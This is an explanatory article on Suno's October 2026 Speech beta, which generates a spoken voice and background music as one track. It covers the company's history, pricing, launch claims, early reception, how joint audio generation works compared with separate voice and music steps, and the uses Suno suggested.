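# Suno's October 2026 expansion from AI music into spoken-word "creative entertainment"

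## Suno before Speech

Suno is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose app generates music with artificial intelligence. A user describes a song in ordinary words and gets a finished recording with lyrics, a singing voice and instruments. Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg founded the company in 2022. Its name means "listen" in Hindi. Suno's largest group of users makes songs for fun, and most of them have no musical training.

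On 1 October 2026 Suno opened a public beta of Speech, a feature that generates a spoken voice and background music as one track. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, announced it in *Introducing Speech (beta)* (2026). Speech was partly a return for the founders, who had worked on the spoken voice before they sold any songs.

### What a user types and gets back

Suno's users write prompts, which are text descriptions of what a generative model should make, on a page called Create. The page has two modes. *Suno*, a company profile by Tianshi (2026) for the investment firm Contrary, gives "a sad acoustic song about rain" as a typical prompt for Simple Mode, which produces two versions of the song. In Advanced Mode, users can also write the lyrics, name the styles, upload audio and move sliders, one of which controls how strange the result may be.

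Shulman, Suno's chief executive, described how a prompt becomes a song on a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, using the example of an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models first write lyrics from "road trip", and the system expands "'90s hip-hop" into more detailed genre and style cues. Suno's own music model then generates the sound from the lyrics and cues. A prompt that short leaves out most of what the user had in mind, so the first attempt probably won't match the trip they imagined. Shulman didn't think this mattered much, since the user can try again.

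People use the app in two ways. Some want a quick joke. Shulman gave his usual example in early 2024 on Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering. Camacho had given his name as Martin at a Starbucks and got a cup marked "Margoo", and a song about Margoo took five seconds to make. Others have a song in their heads and keep changing words and line breaks until it comes out right. At that time, more than half of all use was in the more detailed mode. A year later, Shulman told Yang (2025), in *Inside Suno, the AI Music App You Won't Be Able to Stop*, that few people still fell between these two groups.

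Users can split a finished song into stems, which are separate parts of the recording, such as the vocals or the drums. They can then replace the drums, for example, and keep the vocals. The standard tool separates a song into 12 kinds of stem, while subscribers to the most expensive plan can choose from nearly 100 instruments.

Suno's app deducts credits each time a user generates something, and a song uses about five. Suno has one free plan, Basic, and two paid plans, Pro and Premier. The credit figures in the table come from Suno's *What type of plan do I have?*, the download limits from Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, and the prices from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. The models in the last column belong to v6, the family of music models Suno released in September 2026.

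| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Song downloads | Music models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Free | 50 a day (about 10 songs) | 7 in total | v6-mini |
| Pro | $8–10 | 2,500 a month (about 500 songs) | 20 a month | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini |
| Premier | $24–30 | 10,000 a month (about 2,000 songs) | 60 a month, unlimited from Studio | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini |

The number of songs each plan allows has barely changed since the app's public launch in December 2023, when free users could make ten a day and $10 a month bought 500. Shulman said in January 2025 that nearly half of new users used up their free allowance on their first day.

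Until 3 September 2026, when Suno introduced download limits, paying subscribers could download as many songs as they liked. Suno said the caps were meant to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk, and it left playing songs in the app and sharing them by link unlimited on every plan. Someone who makes a birthday song and sends a friend the link will hardly notice the change, but it affects a subscriber who generates hundreds of tracks a month to release elsewhere much more.

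### From earnings calls to Bark

The four founders met at Kensho, an AI company for financial data that S&P Global bought in 2018. Shulman ran machine learning there and Kucsko ran AI research, while Camacho was chief architect and Freyberg head of strategic initiatives. Nearly all their work dealt with text. The exception was a project to transcribe earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results and take questions from analysts.

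Some of that work is public. *SPGISpeech* (O'Neill, Lavrukhin and colleagues, 2021) released 5,000 hours of earnings calls with professional transcripts, cut into slices of 5 to 15 seconds and covering about 50,000 speakers. Its authors included Shulman, Kucsko and Freyberg, along with several researchers from the chip maker NVIDIA. Speech recognition systems of the time usually produced words without formatting, and further models then added capitals, punctuation and numerals one after another. The Kensho group wanted a single model to turn sound directly into properly formatted text. For example, only the pitch of the voice shows whether "the CEO retired" is a statement or a question, and a model that receives only the words lacks that information. Their best model got 1.7 per cent of characters wrong, and they estimated that at least half of the errors were in formatting.

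The founders brought this preference for one model over a chain of models to Suno. Shulman told Latent Space that the company tried to build as little knowledge about music or speech into its models as possible, even where that made early results worse.

When Suno's founders left Kensho, they planned to build software that would make sense of existing audio, not generate new audio. Tianshi describes it as a tool for searching and analysing music libraries. Shulman says they loved audio but roughly estimated that making good music would take perhaps a hundred times more computing power and much larger models than anyone had. They changed the plan when they found a way to compress sound far more efficiently than the estimate had assumed.

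Suno's first release, though, was Bark, a text-to-speech model published on 20 April 2023. Anyone could download it, and from 1 May its licence allowed commercial use. Suno's *Bark* (2023), the project's own page, describes a model built to generate any kind of audio, with no distinction in principle between speech and song. Bark could laugh, sigh and cry in the middle of a sentence, and it could produce background noise and music. It sometimes sang text that the user had expected it to speak. Users who wanted singing could ask for it by putting musical notes around the words.

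Bark worked best on about 13 seconds of speech at a time. It offered ready-made voices but could not copy a particular person's voice. It also strayed from the script, as Suno warned users. Still, it drew around 19,000 stars in a month on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like.

### Music against advice

Shulman recalled on Latent Space that everyone told the founders an audio company should work on speech because the market was bigger. The advice grew more insistent when Bark, their speech model, became popular. But users on Suno's channel on Discord, a chat service, kept trying to get music out of Bark, and the founders took this as a sign that people were eager to make music. Bark's reception could reasonably have justified focusing on either speech or music, and the founders' own taste seems to have led them to choose music. All four were musicians, and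 they were staying up late to play with the music models.

Shulman has told this story at least three times, with small differences. In the 2024 version, speech is the bigger market. In the version he gave Yang, the alternative is speech recognition, and the team needs a few months to commit to music. By 2026 he was adding that music is a hard business to work in and that speech has many uses for companies. He names no adviser in any version, and all three date from after the choice of music had begun to succeed, so the story may have become a little more dramatic with retelling, though its main point has stayed the same. He also told Sequoia Capital that the founders did hold jam sessions in a basement during their Kensho years, but that this was "not why we started the company".

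Suno's first music product was a Discord bot, launched in mid-2023, an idea the team borrowed from the image generator Midjourney. Shortly before that, the models could only generate 12.5-second clips and did not always sing the words they were given. Shulman expected to stay on Discord for some time, but when Suno released a rather bare web app at the end of the year, 90 per cent of the traffic moved there within five days. Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* described a ten-person company that had just added its song generator to Microsoft's Copilot. The reporter asked for a funky song about AI hype and got two, each 80 seconds long.

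Suno was still doing some work on speech in early 2024, when it collaborated with NVIDIA on a model called Parakeet. A Latent Space host asked Shulman whether he still regarded Suno as a music company. Shulman said he did, but that this did not rule out related projects the team was well placed to do.

Speech fits that answer. It takes Suno back to the spoken voice, but not into the market people had recommended in 2023, when the case for speech rested largely on business customers. Brody wrote instead about making bedtime stories for the staff's own children and turning friends' text messages into overblown dramatic readings, and he did not mention Bark.

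### From song generator to consumer app

For its first two years as a public product, Suno mostly worked on making songs longer and better. Songs could last 80 seconds in December 2023, two minutes with the v3 model in March 2024, four minutes with v3.5 that summer and eight minutes with v4.5 in May 2025. The company released an iPhone app in July 2024 and an Android app that December. From mid-2025 it put more effort into features built around songs, such as Hooks. Suno (2026) gives dates for most of these launches in its blog index, but Hooks appears only in Suno's *What's New*, an undated list, between a June 2025 update and the September 2025 release of v5.

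- Mid-2025: Hooks, a feed of short videos in which users pair their own footage with a Suno song, much as on TikTok.
- 25 September 2025: Studio, a workstation in the browser for arranging stems on a timeline and generating new ones, for Premier subscribers only.
- 26 March 2026: Voices, which lets users record their own voice and use it in generated songs, released together with the v5.5 model.
- 9 September 2026: v6, a family of three music models developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, to replace all of Suno's earlier ones.

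Shulman thought Voices mattered because, as he told Sequoia Capital, people grow more attached to a song when they hear themselves in it, and a friend who receives it will care more about a familiar voice than a better unfamiliar one. In *Introducing v6* (2026), Shulman described models for different kinds of user: v6 for people who know what they want, v6-wild for those who want a surprise, and the faster v6-mini for everyone, including free users.

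Suno's app could already generate audio other than songs before Speech. By early 2026, paying users could use a mode called Sounds to generate a single noise, such as footsteps, breaking glass or an airhorn. Suno offered these mainly as raw material for people making music or sound effects. It released Speech 22 days after v6.

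## The October 2026 launch and the month of testing before it

Brody announced Speech on Suno's blog in the late afternoon, Eastern time, on 1 October 2026. He wrote that Suno had "spent the past month testing Speech with a small group of users" and was now opening the beta to everyone.

### A test that overlapped with v6

If the test began a full month before the announcement, it started around 1 September, about a week before Suno released v6. Brody may have been rounding, so the test could have started closer to the v6 release. Either way, a few people were testing a spoken-word model while Suno was replacing all its music models. Most of the dates in the table come from *Suno Guide*, an independent handbook for Suno users, updated on 2 December 2026.

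| Date in 2026 | What Suno did |
|---|---|
| Around 1 September | Began testing Speech, if Brody meant a full month |
| 3 September | Introduced limits on song downloads |
| 8 September | Announced its partnership with the music company Believe |
| 9 September | Released v6 and retired its older music models |
| 1 October | Opened Speech to all users |
| 5 October | Let users publish their songs as albums |
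| 28 October | Opened a beta that connects Suno to assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT |
| 17 November | Released Visuals, which makes video clips and album art for songs |

Suno agreed to retire the old models when it settled a lawsuit with Warner Music Group in November 2025, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). No similar obligation to release Speech is publicly known, so Suno was probably free to choose the release date, which came only three weeks after the biggest change to its music models.

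Brody spoke for the company at both launches. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), he described the v6 models as faster and of higher quality. Suno listed six new abilities in its release note for v6, all for making or editing songs. Neither Brody's post nor the later release note for Speech links the Speech model to v6. If the test did begin around 1 September, though, Suno must have had a working version of Speech before v6 came out.

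Brody did not say how many people took part in the test or how Suno picked them, and he mentioned no changes the company made in response to their feedback. Suno had two million paying subscribers by February 2026, so "small" could mean a few dozen people or several thousand.

The choice of testers would affect which problems Suno could find during the month. Longtime subscribers know how to reword a prompt until they get the result they want, so they could easily miss a problem that a newcomer would run into within five minutes. Friends of the staff would tend to be too kind in their feedback.

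The post also omits the testers' own experience. Brody described only uses that the staff had found while developing Speech, such as giving ordinary voice notes "unnecessarily epic scores". What the outside users made, and whether they came back to make more after the first few days, would be better evidence of demand for Speech than the staff's enthusiasm.

### What Brody and Shulman said

Brody opened by saying that new tools let more people enjoy turning an idea into music, a story or art, and find fulfilment in "the simple act of making something". Suno calls this "creative entertainment", and Brody predicted that it would "define the next wave of consumer technology". He wrote that music "will always be at the heart of Suno and what we build", and added that the company's vision had "always extended to other forms of human expression".

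The Indian news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported Shulman's remarks the next morning, less than seven hours after Brody's post, in a short Telugu article on Suno's new tool. The article quotes him directly as saying that people can write their own poem and add to its charm with beautiful background music. It then paraphrases his larger claim that Suno aims to be the destination for all kinds of creative entertainment.

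The Telugu article spells out the English words "creator entertainment". This is probably a slip, since Brody used "creative entertainment" in a post at almost the same time. The phrases differ slightly in meaning. In the media business, "creators" are usually people who make videos or podcasts for an audience, whereas Brody was writing about people who enjoy making something whether or not anyone else hears it. The article is good evidence that Shulman described Suno as a destination, but it doesn't establish his exact words in English.

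Shulman was also confident that the music industry would come to embrace AI. Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment, two of the largest record companies, were still suing Suno when he said this.

Brody and Shulman stress different things, though they don't contradict each other. Brody was writing on Suno's blog, where many readers had presumably come for songs and might have worried that the company was losing interest in music. Shulman was addressing a wider public, and the chief executive of a company worth more than $5 billion has good reason to talk about where it could grow.

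### Access, price and limits

Suno announced in its release note that Speech works on the web and on mobile. It is available on every plan, including the free one, according to *Suno Guide*. The user types an idea, a poem or a complete script, then describes the voice and the style of music.

Suno has often limited new features to paying customers, at least at first. Sounds and Studio still require a subscription, and Suno did not announce a trial of Voices for free users until August, more than four months after paying subscribers got it. But free users had access to Speech on the first day. Suno may have wanted feedback from as many kinds of people as possible, and someone who has never thought of making a song might still try making a bedtime story.

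Neither Brody's post nor the release note states how many credits a Speech prompt uses. The credit table in *Suno Guide*, which its author checked on 25 November, lists songs, stems and visuals but not Speech. If a Speech prompt used 10 credits, as a v6 prompt for two songs does, the free plan would cover five a day.

By late November, Suno had also added a more expensive plan, Platinum, which costs $120 a month and includes 15,000 song credits and 120 song downloads. It is unclear from the two announcements of Speech whether a spoken track counts towards the download limits on this or any other plan. The answer matters more to a podcaster who needs the audio file for every episode than to a parent who plays bedtime stories from the app.

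Suno's announcements give no maximum length for Speech, which matters more for stories than for jokes. All three v6 models can generate up to eight minutes of music at a time, but Suno did not state whether the same limit applies to Speech.

Suno did not list the languages that Speech can handle. British accents were the only regional speech Brody wrote about. Andhrajyothy, for example, told its readers that they could set their own poems to music, but Suno did not say in its announcements whether Speech would read a poem aloud in Telugu.

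### Admitted faults

Before October, people were already getting spoken tracks out of Suno's song models, with some effort. *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing*, a 2026 guide with prompts for the v5 model, recommended asking for quiet backing music with a steady pulse and very little melody, because the voice usually drifted into singing if the music became too catchy. The guide described half-spoken, half-sung results as common. For these, it suggested keeping the best attempt, simplifying the music, adding pauses and removing any rhymes, then generating another small batch.

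The advice to take out rhymes doesn't suit anyone who wants to hear a poem, and each extra batch used credits. Speech should remove most of this work if it reliably speaks when users want it to. Brody didn't claim that it always does, and warned users that "beta really does mean beta".

He named two faults, both in the delivery of the words. Occasionally, he wrote, "British accents can wander off to Australia and back", and dramatic pauses "may be *very* dramatic". An overlong pause might go unnoticed in a meditation, where listeners expect silence. A wandering accent could even improve a dramatic reading of a friend's text message, but it would be more distracting in a bedtime story.

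Brody didn't mention that Bark tended to stray from the script and sing lines meant to be spoken, which are arguably more serious problems. Suno may have fixed both in Speech, or Brody may have picked the faults that made the best jokes. He gave no error rates, so readers couldn't tell whether "occasionally" meant one track in ten or one in a thousand.

Brody promised that Suno would keep improving Speech as it learned what people liked and what didn't work. Between 5 October and 6 November, Suno added seven more entries to its public list of new features. They covered albums, two rounds of changes to Studio, collaboration tools, an iPhone update, the link to AI assistants and a daily songwriting challenge. None mentioned Speech. Companies often adjust a model without announcing it, so Suno may still have fixed the accents.

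### Early reception

Within five days, outlets had covered Speech in at least five languages, and much of the coverage closely followed Suno's announcement. Europa Press' *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026) presented it to Spanish-speaking readers as a way to generate narration. Digimuziek's *Suno Speech* (2026) explained to Dutch readers that they would no longer have to find background music separately and mix it under a voice. The article included the same promotional video as Brody's post.

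The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) carried a report from the technology site IT Home, *业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026). Its headline called Speech an industry first, but the text attributed that claim to Suno. The claim is open to question because Runway's *Creating with Seed Audio 1.0* describes a model that can also combine speech, sound effects and music in a single clip.

The French technology site Clubic was less enthusiastic. In *Le générateur de musique par IA Suno ne s'arrête plus au son*, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) asked whether features like this were reliable and produced good work, and noted that even Suno's own answer was mixed. The full headline presented singing as the new feature, with the words "can now sing", but Suno had been generating singing for three years and the new feature was speech.

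By early December 2026, no independent reviewer seems to have published a careful test of Speech, so most of what the public knows about its quality comes from Suno. A simple test could run the same scripts many times in several accents and count the wrong words, overlong pauses and lines that Speech sang by mistake.

*Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the software directory Tools.us.org, summarises 100 App Store reviews of Suno from 24 October to 3 November, but speech is not among the themes it lists. Thirty-one reviewers said they enjoyed the app or recommended it to others, and eight complained about the cost of a subscription or about subscriber-only features. Three complained about the latest update, but Suno had released several other features by then, and the page doesn't specify which change they meant. The directory sorts reviews with fixed keyword rules, so it could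 have missed a comment about a bedtime story or a strange accent if no rule covered it.

The app averaged 4.9 out of 5 in the American App Store in early November, from about 390,000 ratings. Those ratings are for the whole app and go back to its release, so even a strong reaction to Speech would barely have changed the average.

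## How one model can make voice and music together

A parent who wants a bedtime story from Speech types an idea, such as a hedgehog who can't sleep, or pastes in a story they have already written. They then describe a voice, such as an old man speaking slowly, and a style of music, such as soft piano. Suno's app gives them a finished track with the piano playing under the voice. If the parent typed only an idea, the system also has to write the story. Suno uses language models to write lyrics from short song prompts and may do the same here, but it hasn't confirmed this.

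### What Suno has disclosed

Suno has not published details of Speech's architecture, training data or sound quality. Brody called Speech the first audio model to produce voice and music "together as one cohesive track". In its release note, Suno wrote that the model creates both "in one take". These descriptions suggest that a single model produces the voice and music, but they don't explain how it does so.

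IT Home's report on 新浪网 went further and described Speech as an end-to-end model, which turns text directly into finished sound instead of making a voice and then adding music. The reporter introduced this claim with the Chinese word for "reportedly" and named no source. The claim is a natural reading of Suno's wording, but outsiders can't easily check it, because a well-made pipeline with separate voice and music steps also delivers a single audio file.

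Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno's early breakthroughs had produced a "totally generic music-making machine", limited only by what users could describe. That fits with one general model making both voice and music, but he was talking about songs, so any explanation of Speech has to draw on models with published designs, including Suno's own Bark. Speech may differ from them in any detail.

### The pipeline

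People who want music behind a spoken voice usually make the two separately and combine them. The work has five steps:

1. A text-to-speech program turns the script into a recording of a voice.
2. The producer picks a piece of music from a library or generates one with a music model.
3. The producer lines the two up, for example by starting the music three seconds before the first word, and trims or repeats the music to fit.
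4. The producer lowers the music wherever the voice is speaking, which sound engineers call ducking.
5. Mixing software adds the two recordings together.

The last two steps amount to a short formula:

x(t) = v(t) + g(t) · m(t)

Here x is the finished track, v the voice and m the music, all at time t. The gain, g, sets how loud the music is and changes over time. It might be 1 during the opening bars, then fall to 0.25 when the old man starts speaking, making the music about 12 decibels quieter. It would rise again when he finishes. Many programs set g automatically by measuring how loud the voice is.

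A pipeline lets the producer change either recording without affecting the other. But g only affects the loudness of the music, so adjusting it can't make the pianist sustain a chord while the hedgehog holds its breath. If the music model received only the words "soft piano", its output contains no information about where the story pauses.

A producer can reduce this problem by generating the voice first, noting the pauses and asking for music with breaks in the same places. Film composers do something similar when they write for scenes that are already edited. Even then, the music doesn't influence the voice, so the old man won't slow down to match the piano.

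The StepFun-Audio Team's *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes the automated pipeline that the team, part of the Chinese AI company StepFun, used to make training examples of speech with other sounds. A language model filled in scene outlines with spoken lines, sound effects, durations and timings, and specialised models generated each sound as a separate stem. The team then removed failed or inaudible stems, evened out and aligned the rest, and set each one's volume in the mix according to how prominent and how far away it should be.

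### Joint generation

In joint generation, a single model learns p(x | text, style), the distribution of the whole track given the text and the style. It uses the recordings in its training data to learn which complete tracks are likely for a given prompt, then produces one without having to make a separate voice track v or music track m.

Many audio models generate a track from beginning to end in short slices. If c stands for everything in the prompt, such a model works with this product:

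p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

Each slice depends on the prompt and on all the sound before it, both voice and music. If the piano has just begun a rising phrase, the voice may be more likely to pause than to say another word. Once the voice pauses, the piano may become more likely to play a louder phrase. A pipeline that makes the voice and music separately has no such connection between them.

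A slice can't depend on sound that comes later, but the prompt contains the full script, so the music can build towards a dramatic line before the voice reaches it. Other models use flow matching, which starts with random noise for the whole clip and gradually turns it into sound, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning.

A joint model can still fit voice and music together poorly, because it can only learn the relationships in its training tracks. Radio dramas and film trailers contain many pauses carefully timed to the music. Tracks from a simple pipeline contain few, and a model trained mainly on them would probably reproduce the pipeline's weaknesses. StepFun's training data included some artificial mixtures of speech and music, but its report doesn't explain how the team timed the music in them. Suno has published nothing about the tracks it used to train Speech.

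Researchers could test this without access to the model. They could generate the same script a hundred times, check whether the voice resumes on a strong musical beat more often than chance, and repeat the test on a pipeline with similar voices and music. If Speech did no better than the pipeline, joint generation would be convenient for Suno's engineers but make no difference that listeners could hear.

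Some evidence suggests that a model benefits from learning speech and music together. *UniSonate* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one flow-matching model trained on speech, music and sound effects. It reports that this made speech more expressive and improved the structure of the audio, compared with models trained on a single task. But UniSonate handles speech and music as separate tasks, so this doesn't show that a joint model times its pauses well.

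### Audio tokens

Digital audio is a long list of measurements called samples. At 48,000 samples a second, one minute of sound contains 2.88 million samples, or twice that in stereo. This rate is only an example. *Suno Guide* found a third-party page that listed it for Suno's v5 songs, but no confirmation from Suno. At any common rate, predicting samples one by one would be very slow, and it would be hard for the model to connect the end of a story with its beginning.

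Developers avoid this with a codec, software that compresses sound and later rebuilds it. The codec divides the recording into short frames. For each frame, it searches a numbered table of sound patterns, called a codebook, and stores the number of the closest match as an audio token. One match is a rough approximation, so the codec uses a second codebook to describe the remaining error, a third to describe what is still missing, and so on.

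Bark, the speech model Suno released before it turned to songs, worked this way. Suno (2023) described it as a GPT-style model, which predicts the next token from the earlier ones, combined with a codec called EnCodec. Many older text-to-speech programs first converted text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, but no phoneme represents a laugh or a drum. Bark converted text directly into audio tokens, so it could produce laughter and music as well as words.

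Bark used eight codebooks, and EnCodec's 24 kHz version produces 75 frames a second, which comes to 36,000 tokens for each minute of audio. This figure is a calculation, because Suno's description of Bark doesn't give a token rate. StepAudio 3 Gen, a much newer model, uses longer frames and more codebooks.

| One minute of sound, single channel | Frames or samples a second | Numbers in each | Total numbers |
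|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at 48,000 a second | 48,000 | 1 | 2,880,000 |
| Samples at 24,000 a second | 24,000 | 1 | 1,440,000 |
| EnCodec tokens, as in Bark | 75 | 8 | 36,000 |
| StepAudio 3 Gen tokens | 12.5 | 16 | 12,000 |

Both codecs rebuild sound at 24,000 samples a second, so the fair comparison is with 1.44 million samples a minute. Bark uses 40 times fewer tokens than that, and StepAudio 3 Gen uses 120 times fewer. Comparing with 2.88 million would double both factors, but only because that figure assumes a sample rate twice as high.

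StepAudio 3 Gen also divides the work between two models. A large language model predicts only the first token in each frame, which means 750 predictions for a minute of sound. A much smaller model then fills in the other 15. For frame t, with tokens c₀ to c₁₅, the calculation is:

p(c₀, …, c₁₅ | past) = p(c₀ | past) · p(c₁ | z, c₀) · … · p(c₁₅ | z, c₀, …, c₁₄)

The symbol z stands for the large model's internal summary of everything up to that point. During training, the codec stores most of the content information in the early tokens and leaves finer acoustic detail to the later ones, so the large model can focus on what happens next in the track. The large model can work with about 44 minutes of audio at once, according to the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report*, whereas Bark was built for about 13 seconds.

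Each frame in this system lasts 80 milliseconds, and its tokens represent all the sound in that time. If the old man is halfway through the word "hedgehog" while the piano plays a chord, the same 16 numbers represent both. The model can therefore generate narration with music the same way it generates narration alone.

Bark could also produce mixed sound, though users had little control over it. Its preset voices were short audio samples that the model continued, and Suno wrote that Bark tried to preserve any music or background noise in a sample along with the voice. Suno warned that the result might be anything from perfect speech to several people arguing at a baseball game, recorded with bad microphones.

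The same design may help explain why accents shift in Speech. Bark had no separate accent control. When a user combined English text with a German voice sample, the model usually produced English with a German accent because it continued the pattern in the sample. If Speech works similarly, the accent in each slice of sound depends on the slices before it, so a few Australian vowels could make more of them likely.

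Bark also strayed from its script, and StepFun's report describes one way to discourage this. After the main training, the team had the model generate 16 versions of each request and rewarded the better ones. For spoken requests, speech recognition software transcribed every version, and the team calculated the reward as:

R = (s / 100) · exp(−3e)

The score s, from 0 to 100, measures how well the audio matches the instructions. The error rate e is based on the differences between the transcript and the script. A version keeps about 74 per cent of its score at an error rate of 10 per cent, about 22 per cent at 50 per cent, and nothing above that.

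The team also used this method on mixtures of speech and other sounds. Loud music makes words harder for the software to recognise, so a model trained with this reward could also learn to keep the music down while someone is speaking. In a pipeline, the producer has to set g to get the same effect.

### Correcting one word

Suppose the parent's story is perfect except that the old man calls the hedgehog Ellen instead of Ellie. In a pipeline, the producer regenerates that sentence and puts it in the same place, without changing the music. If the new sentence is slightly longer, the producer may have to move the later ones by a fraction of a second.

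A joint model has no separate recording of the voice to correct. The simplest solution is to generate the whole track again, but the new version may have a different voice, different music and a new mistake. Longer stories need more attempts because each sentence adds another chance of a mistake. If a story has 20 sentences, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a mistake, the chance that a complete take has none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A user would need to generate almost three takes on average, or about 56 sentences, to get one without mistakes. If the user could replace sentences individually, the average would be about 21 sentences. The 5 per cent rate is invented, and Suno has published no real one, but the gap widens with length at any rate above zero.

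Another solution is to replace only part of the track. A model can keep the sound on both sides of the mistake and generate the second or two in between, with voice and music together. This is hardest at the edges, where the piano has to continue the same phrase and the old man has to keep the same tone. Suno's v6 can already do something similar for songs by changing a single word of the lyrics and leaving the rest alone. Suno hasn't announced the same ability for Speech.

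The parent could also try to split the track into voice and music, then replace the word in the voice alone. Suno's Split from Mix tool splits songs this way for 10 credits a stem, but only for paying subscribers. Suno hasn't said whether the tool accepts spoken tracks.

Separating voice from music is harder than mixing them, because countless different pairs of recordings would add up to the same total as v and m. The separator has to estimate the right pair based on how voices and instruments usually sound. Mistakes can leave a trace of piano in the voice or a faint "Ellen" in the music.

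Suno's stems also may not be exact parts of the original song. *Suno Guide* cites a 2025 forum discussion in which one user added the stems together, subtracted them from the full song and didn't get silence. The user inferred that Suno might generate new audio for the stems. One forum post is weak evidence, and Suno has updated the tool since. But if the voice is regenerated, it could differ slightly from the one the parent liked.

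Developers could instead train a joint model to produce two streams of tokens at once, one for the voice and one for the music, with each stream depending on the other. That would keep the shared timing and still give users separate parts to edit. Suno hasn't disclosed whether Speech does this. Separate parts would matter much more to an author with a 20-minute story than to someone making a joke about a friend's text message, who can just try again.

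### Was Speech the first?

Brody evidently meant a speaking voice. Taken literally, his claim is false, because a song with a singer is also "voice and music together as one cohesive track", and Suno had been generating such songs since 2023. The release note is clearer, since it mentions a speech and its soundtrack.

Suno's models could produce speech before this expansion. In April 2023, Bark could generate both speech and music, but only in short pieces and not reliably. Users also got narration over music from Suno's later song models, which weren't designed for it, with workarounds like those in *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing*.

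Two speech models from 2025 come closer. Boson AI, an American start-up, released Higgs Audio v2 in July and said it could generate speech and background music at the same time. Microsoft's VibeVoice, released in August, generates long podcast-style conversations and sometimes added background music that users hadn't requested. VibeVoice is the weaker precedent, since users couldn't reliably choose the music or turn it off, but Higgs Audio v2 contradicts the broad version of Suno's claim.

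Researchers have also published several models they call "unified", a term that can be misleading here. *UniMoE-Audio* (2025) presents one model for speech and music that matched or beat specialised models in some tests. But the paper tests speech and music separately, so its results don't show that the model can combine them in one track.

*InstructAudio* (2025) also claims to present the first single model that generates speech and music from written instructions without a sample recording. The researchers limited music to clips of 5 to 20 seconds so that they could train the model on music and speech together. They reported that its output sounded less natural than that of models that copy a sample. UniSonate extended the idea to sound effects in April 2026. All three are evidence that one model can learn to make both kinds of sound, but they are weak evidence against Suno's claim, which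 was about putting both in the same track.

StepAudio 3 Gen is a much more direct challenge because it is very close to what Suno announced, though its prompts are more technical. Users write a prompt in three parts, which cover the speakers, the scene and a script. The script can contain spoken lines, sound effects and descriptions of background music, in the order they should happen. One model then generates the whole scene.

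In 500 comparisons that StepFun ran against five other systems, listeners chose StepAudio 3 Gen's Chinese speech as the more human-sounding 82 per cent of the time. In a separate StepFun test of creating voices from written descriptions, the model won 75.5 per cent of its comparisons. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* describes speech with music and provides audio samples, but gives no score for it. The report therefore shows that StepFun had built the ability before Speech opened to the public, but not how well it works.

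StepFun's report and Suno's Speech date from about the same time. The report cites web pages that the team visited on 11 September 2026, when Suno was probably already testing Speech in private. Suno could argue that it had a working model before StepFun published, but not before Higgs Audio v2 came out, because that model had been public for more than a year.

In a report on 新浪网, IT Home made the narrower claim that Speech was the first closed-source model to generate a reading and original background music in a single pass. Closed-source means that the company doesn't release the model, so the claim excludes the clearest earlier examples, Bark and Higgs Audio v2, which anyone can download. IT Home gave no evidence for the claim, and Suno didn't use the "closed-source" qualification in its announcements. Seed Audio 1.0, the combined speech and music model that Runway offers, may contradict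 even this narrower claim.

Suno has a better case for a first in products than for the first in audio models that Brody claimed. Speech may be the first feature in a widely used music app that lets people with no technical knowledge describe a voice and a soundtrack and get both as one finished track. That would be an achievement in design and distribution.

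## Poems, meditations, speeches and children's stories

Suno suggested four main uses for Speech. Brody listed meditations, poems, pep talks and bedtime stories among the things staff had made during development, but didn't describe any of them. Suno's release note paired bedtime stories with soft piano and "hype speeches" with stadium drums. Europa Press reported that users could also choose the narrator's accent.

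The requests look alike, but the results have to sound very different. A meditation may need two dozen 15-second silences, while a single one would ruin a pep talk. The most relevant research predates Speech and covers other software, human readers or music alone, so it offers clues about where Speech might do well or badly but doesn't measure how good it is.

### How long the texts last

The length of a spoken track depends on the number of words, the speed of the voice and the pauses:

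T = 60w / r + s

T is the length in seconds, w the number of words, r the speaking rate in words a minute, and s the total length of any pauses beyond those of ordinary speech. At 130 words a minute, a relaxed pace for a narrator, a 120-word poem takes about 55 seconds and a 600-word story about 4.6 minutes. The other word counts and all the pauses in the table are invented, but plausible for each kind of text.

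| Text | Words | Speaking time | Extra pauses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 120 | 55 s | 15 of half a second | 1 min 3 s |
| Pep talk | 260 | 2 min | 6 of 2 seconds | 2 min 12 s |
| Bedtime story | 600 | 4 min 37 s | 10 of 1.5 seconds | 4 min 52 s |
| Meditation | 400 | 3 min 5 s | 24 of 15 seconds | 9 min 5 s |

The meditation has two-thirds as many words as the story and lasts nearly twice as long.

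Suno did not announce a length limit for Speech. If the limit were eight minutes, as it is for v6 songs, Speech could read 1,040 words at this pace without extra pauses. The poem, the pep talk and the story would fit easily, but the meditation would run over by about a minute. Suno's *How long will my song be?* directs users who want a longer song to Extend, a tool that adds more music to the end. If Extend also worked on spoken tracks, it would have to keep the same narrator in the added section, and listeners would probably notice a different voice sooner than they would notice a different guitar in a song.

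The speaking rate also greatly affects the running time. Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 77 studies of people reading English aloud and found an average of 183 words a minute. At that speed the story would take 3 minutes 17 seconds before pauses, which is rather fast for a bedtime story. Users can ask for a slow voice, but Suno hasn't announced a setting for the exact speed.

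### Poems

Andhrajyothy reported that Shulman's example of a use for Speech was a poem the user had written. This use is demanding because the writer already knows how the poem should sound and will notice departures from it.

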